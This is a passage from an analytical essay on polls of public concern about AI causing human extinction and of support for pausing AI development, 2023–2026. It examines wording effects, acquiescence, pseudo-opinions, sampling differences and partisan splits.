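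Other pollsters had already tested the same statement on AI. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 citizens on 1–5 June, 55% agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The UK government surveyed several countries, where agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

All these polls used the agree/disagree format, so acquiescence may have raised agreement in every one, but it cannot easily explain why AIPI's result was so much higher. The number of undecided people cannot easily explain the gap either, because among those who took a side, 86% agreed in AIPI's poll, compared with 75% in YouGov's. AIPI surveyed voters instead of all citizens, and its questionnaire contained many other items about the dangers of AI. If respondents saw those items first, an order effect could have raised agreement.

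Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement. The results were nearly identical, with 58% in support and 22% opposed. This does not rule out acquiescence, because "support" is also the agreeable answer and people may have wanted to seem consistent. A better test would give half the sample the opposite statement, that extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority, and check whether as many people disagreed with it as agreed with the original.

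AIPI's own poll offers some evidence that acquiescence was not overwhelming. When voters chose between slowing AI down and developing it faster, 72% preferred slowing. When asked whether they agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 62% did. Acquiescence should have pushed the second figure up. However, the second question also included stopping progress altogether, which the first did not.

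Respondents could also agree with the statement without having to give up another priority or accept slower progress in medicine. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies to put it into practice.

### Later pause results

AIPI did ask about a specific policy, "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which 49% supported and 25% opposed. AIPI favours caution on AI, yet this was the lowest support in any of the year's main pause polls. In August, YouGov repeated the short version of its question, without the letter or any arguments, and still found a majority for a six-month pause.

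| Poll (2023) | What respondents considered | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, April | pause on advanced AI | 56% | 21% | 73% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | pause, with both sides' views | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov, June | six-month pause on some kinds of AI | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| AIPI, July | legally enforced pause on research | 49% | 25% | 66% |
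| YouGov, August | six-month pause on some kinds of AI | 57% | 19% | 75% |

Support in AIPI's poll was seven points below YouGov's June figure, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four. The most likely reason is that AIPI's version mentioned legal enforcement and set no end date. The difference between polling voters and polling all citizens may also have contributed. In March, Public First had tested an even stricter policy, a ban on new AI research, which 24% thought was a good idea and 48% a bad one. Support for restricting AI in 2023 therefore depended heavily on how strict the restriction was.

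Support on YouGov's short question barely changed, at 57% or 58% in April (depending on rounding), 56% in June and 57% in August. But strong support rose from 30% in June to 36% in August, slightly more than chance would normally explain. The August survey also asked about 15 worrying uses of AI, such as deepfakes, and those questions may have strengthened opinions if they came first.

### Opinions made up on the spot

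Stable results do not prove that people had thought about a pause before a pollster mentioned it. People sometimes invent answers on the spot, which survey researchers call pseudo-opinions. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such law existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. In 1995, *The Washington Post* repeated the test on a national sample, and 43% gave one.

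Asking people first whether they have an opinion removes most of these answers. When Bishop's team did this, fewer than one in ten claimed to have an opinion about the imaginary law. Listing "not sure" among the answers, as YouGov does, is a weaker filter, because people see it next to options that make them look better informed. None of the pause polls in the table is known to have asked first whether people had an opinion.

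Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that, of 11,201 adults surveyed that summer, 33% had heard a lot about AI, 56% a little and 10% nothing at all. But having heard a little about AI gives people little basis for a view on whether to halt its development for six months. Rethink Priorities acknowledged the problem and said that more work was needed to make sure its questions captured meaningful attitudes.

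One reply is that even a made-up answer draws on real attitudes, such as distrust of technology companies or a general preference for caution. If so, it may predict how people will react once they hear more about AI. Around 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied answers about obscure bills in Congress and found that people guessed what a bill was about from its name, then answered according to their broader views.

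Morning Consult's results allow a rough test of this reply. The firm separated out the 1,362 respondents who had heard at least something about artificial general intelligence (AI able to perform any task a human can) or the "singularity" (the point when such AI overtakes human intelligence). Of these, 65% supported a pause, 24% opposed it and 11% had no opinion. Subtracting them from the full sample leaves 841 people who had heard little or nothing, of whom 42% supported a pause, 16% opposed it and 42% had no opinion.

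Awareness made a large difference to whether people had an opinion, but almost none to which side they took. Among those who took a side, 73% of the aware group and 72% of the unaware group supported a pause. Greater awareness might lead many of the undecided to take a side, with about the same share supporting a pause.

The test has weaknesses. People who had heard of these ideas were more often men, graduates and users of AI, so they may have differed from the others in ways that happened to cancel out. Some may also have exaggerated what they knew: 47% of people who had not used an AI application in the past month said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial general intelligence.

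As an issue becomes prominent, it also attracts political argument, which a comparison within one week in April cannot capture. In July 2023, AIPI found almost no difference between the parties on AI as a threat to human existence, with 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans concerned. AI was also a minor political issue, which fewer than 1% of people named as the most important, according to AI Impacts. Opinions formed in those conditions may change when party leaders take sides. In its 1995 experiment, *The Washington Post* told some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the imaginary law and others that Republicans in Congress did. More people then offered an opinion, and they tended to follow their own party.

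## 2024 to 2026: the repeated extinction question and newer wordings

YouGov kept asking how concerned people were about AI ending the human race, and barely changed the wording. The 2026 version spells out "artificial intelligence (AI)", while YouGov (2023) used only "AI" in its November poll.

| Interview dates | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
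| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Nanji reports the late-2024 figure in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov (2025) published the next two. By spring 2026, concern had returned almost exactly to its starting level after a dip of seven to ten points.

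### The dip and the recovery

YouGov reported the change from 37% to 43% as a rise in concern. Taken alone, the change is of borderline statistical significance. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so a change has to exceed √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points to be significant. Six points is just above that threshold, and because both percentages are rounded, the difference between the two samples could have been anything from five to seven points.

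The neighbouring polls strengthen the evidence for a rise. The two low readings average 36.5%, and the two after them average 44%. Pooling the polls in pairs lowers the threshold for statistical significance to about 3.8 points, half the observed difference of 7.5. Picking the pairs after seeing the results makes the rise look somewhat more significant than it is, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

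Answers to a broader YouGov question followed the same pattern, rising in the first half of 2025 and then levelling off. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April, 47% in June and 46% in spring 2026.

Pew's random panel shows no sign of a dip. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in summer 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. However, that question is about general mood and doesn't mention extinction. Pew also interviewed people in August 2024 and June 2025, before and after YouGov's two low readings, so it could have missed a dip lasting several months.

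Pew's longer record shows a large change, but it happened earlier. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned than excited about AI. That share rose 14 points, to 52%, in under eight months. YouGov first asked about extinction in the middle of that period, so its series may leave out much of the rise.

### Same words, different questionnaires

In spring 2026, the extinction question was the last of the 30 questions YouGov reported. The interview included another 55, but YouGov did not say where they appeared. Respondents had already compared AI with human professionals at tasks from translation to surgery, and said whether they thought it would become more intelligent than people. They had also seen ten harms drawn at random from a list of 15 that included deepfakes, job losses and harmful weapons. They then answered questions about conscious AI, whether it should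 have legal rights, and who is responsible when AI encourages people to hurt themselves. Immediately before the extinction question, YouGov asked whether they would rather trust military leaders or AI with decisions about deadly force, and only 3% chose AI.

All this could have pushed the answers either way. Half an hour spent thinking about AI's dangers might have made extinction seem more plausible, or extinction might have seemed far-fetched next to deepfakes, which concerned 81%. Even the least worrying item on the list, the reinforcement of social biases, concerned 65%, 20 points more than extinction did.

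YouGov ran the November 2023 poll in a single day, probably as one of its short Daily Questions, with few earlier questions to influence the answers. The result was still within two points of the 2026 figure. Two very different questionnaires in April 2023 also both produced 46%. Neither comparison is an experiment, but large question-order effects would have had to cancel out both times to produce such similar results.

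The polls from late 2024 onwards can be compared with one another more fairly than the full set can. Their published results cover many of the same topics, including AI's effects on society and on respondents' own jobs, so they seem to come from versions of one long questionnaire. This makes the rise since March 2025 more likely to be a real change, and comparisons with 2023 less certain.

The share of people who said they were "not sure" also rose, to 18% in spring 2026 from 11% in November 2023 and 13% in the first poll. This increase holds down the overall share who were concerned. Among people who had a view, 54% were concerned in spring 2026, compared with 48% in November 2023 and 53% on 3 April 2023. Among people without a college degree, 22% were unsure, compared with 10% of graduates.

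### The missing age gap

The 30-point age gap of April 2023 had disappeared three years later, when 43% of adults under 30 and 44% of those aged 65 and over were concerned. The gap changed by 31 points, while chance could explain a change of about 17 points if each of the 2023 groups had about 200 people and the weights were as uneven as in 2026.

YouGov's stricter checks since the Holocaust poll may account for part of this. But people who say yes to everything would have had to make up 30% of the under-30s, a large share, to turn a true 43% into the 60% of April 2023. Removing them also cannot explain the 14-point rise in concern among the oldest group.

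The age gap remained on at least one other question. In August 2025, when YouGov asked people to name the most likely causes of human extinction, 21% of under-30s included AI, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. It would take another poll or two to show whether the spring 2026 result was a lasting change.

### What other YouGov wordings measure

The August 2025 question let people choose up to three causes from a list. YouGov also asked about technology in general, and in October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov poll asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The results range from 16% to 53%:

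| Poll | What respondents considered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | whether AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely | expectation |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | AI causing the end of the human race | 45% concerned | worry once a pollster raises the subject |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | "a technology" causing it | 41% concerned | the same worry, without naming AI |
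| YouGov, August 2025 | up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% chose AI | AI's rank among dangers |

More people called the outcome likely than said it concerned them, although the two polls were five months apart. The verb in "destroy humanity" may have raised the share who called it likely, because someone could agree with the phrase while expecting AI to ruin education and put millions out of work rather than kill everyone.

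The question about technology drew four points less concern than the one about AI, even though it covers a wider danger. This resembles the pattern of April 2023, when naming a cause raised concern. But the margins of error are about 3 and 3.8 points, so chance could explain a gap of up to 4.8 points.

AI scored low on the August 2025 question, as it did on Rethink Priorities' question about the single most likely cause, but both results are compatible with wide concern. The average respondent picked about two causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, ahead of climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The limit on choices also discouraged people from agreeing to everything. Only 2% chose an alien invasion, which had concerned 25% in April 2023.

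However, because respondents could choose only a limited number of items, each answer depended on the rest of the list. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats, 18% to 12%, but they did not necessarily fear it more. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other items.

YouGov's British arm used another wording on 10 September 2026. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This tests whether people take the idea seriously. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably call it realistic while thinking it unlikely, and so could someone who never worries about it.

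### September 2026: polling after another alarm

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. Pollsters reacted as quickly as YouGov had to the 2023 pause letter. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings as a response to that week's warnings.

The polling firm Public First interviewed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The reported shares add up to slightly less, 63%: 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. The moderate group contributes most to the total, which would be 37% without it. "Moderate" is an easy answer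 for someone who has no firm view but does not want to dismiss the danger.

The poll also asked about motives. About half thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought they were marketing.

To find out whether the warnings changed opinion, a pollster needs to ask the same question before and after them. Quinnipiac University, whose polls have long relied on interviewers calling random telephone numbers, did this. Its report *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. The question didn't ask about the catastrophes in the warnings, so fear of extinction could still have risen.

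YouGov's September figures suggest that concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. If each group had about 250 people in each poll, the 19-point rise among liberals is well beyond the 11 points or so that chance could explain.

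In the spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that much of the split was recent, but it does not prove that the split opened in September, because party and ideology are different measures and liberals are a narrower group than Democrats.

President Trump had dismissed the fears and argued that slowing down would help China. *The Washington Post*'s experiment with an imaginary law suggests that people follow such signals from their own party. But conservatives were about as concerned as in 2023, and only liberals' views had changed. Liberals may have been reacting to Trump, to the warnings or to something else.

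The party split also appears in other September polls, though its size depends on the question:

- In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Independents were in between, at 45%.
- In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.
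- The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, as reported by Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

AP-NORC found the partisan split in a probability panel, so it is not unique to opt-in panels. But similar shares of both parties thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

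### Pause, stop or slow down

The September polls also show how much support for a pause depends on the alternative offered. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Among those who took a side, 61% wanted a pause, compared with 66% to 75% in the main pause polls of 2023. The new question gave an argument for each side and came from a different pollster, so the lower figure does not prove that support fell. It also gives no sign that support grew, even in a week of prominent warnings.

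When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which drew on another YouGov poll, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Both results fit the *Politico* figure if many people who favour slowing down would accept a pause when the only alternative is to carry on. If everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group chose a pause, about two in five of its "slow down" group would have to join them to reach 48%. This is only an illustration, since the polls had different samples, but it suggests that the people who say yes to a pause in a yes-or-no question include two sizeable groups who want different policies.

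Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Eighty-six percent supported the requirement and 9% opposed it, a far larger majority than any pause has received. But the wording doesn't specify how much development would slow, so people who expect almost no delay and people who want a long one could both support it.

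### Comparisons with random samples

None of these polls asked a random sample YouGov's exact extinction question. Quinnipiac came fairly close, and found 73% concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 28 points more than YouGov had found in the spring.

A lopsided answer scale did much to raise the AI Policy Institute's 2023 figure to 76%, but Quinnipiac, like YouGov, offered two levels of concern and two of unconcern. Undecided people explain some of the gap between Quinnipiac and YouGov, since only 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer while 18% told YouGov they were not sure. Excluding these people gives 74% for Quinnipiac and 54% for YouGov, which leaves a gap of about 20 points.

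Wording probably explains a good part of that. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten", like the AI Policy Institute's "could eventually pose a threat", describes a much less definite event than YouGov's question does. It also doesn't specify who would be behind the threat. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

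The warnings came between the two polls and may have contributed to the difference, but even among liberals, YouGov's September figure was only 61%. Quinnipiac's random sample and interviewers might also have made a difference. Whatever the causes, the comparison offers no evidence that relying on volunteers led YouGov to overstate the public's concern.

The questions about the pace of AI match more closely, and on these YouGov's opt-in respondents do look more worried. In May 2026, 71% of respondents to an *Economist*/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). When AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought so. Another 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

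Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so chance would not normally produce a seven-point gap. AP-NORC polled after the warnings, which should have narrowed or reversed the gap. If YouGov's panel caused the whole gap and overstated concern about extinction by the same amount, the spring figure would fall from 45% to 38%. Both kinds of sample show a clear majority on the pace of AI.

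### A danger few people vote on

Concern about extinction is a poor measure of how much the issue matters to people. The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

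A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, people who said AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

These results are not enough to conclude that voters "don't care." A voter limited to two choices and struggling with rent and medical bills may leave out something that seems decades away, and the extinction question specified no time frame. Many of the 27% may also have given a quick answer to an unfamiliar question, without holding a belief strong enough to affect anything else.

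Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned it.
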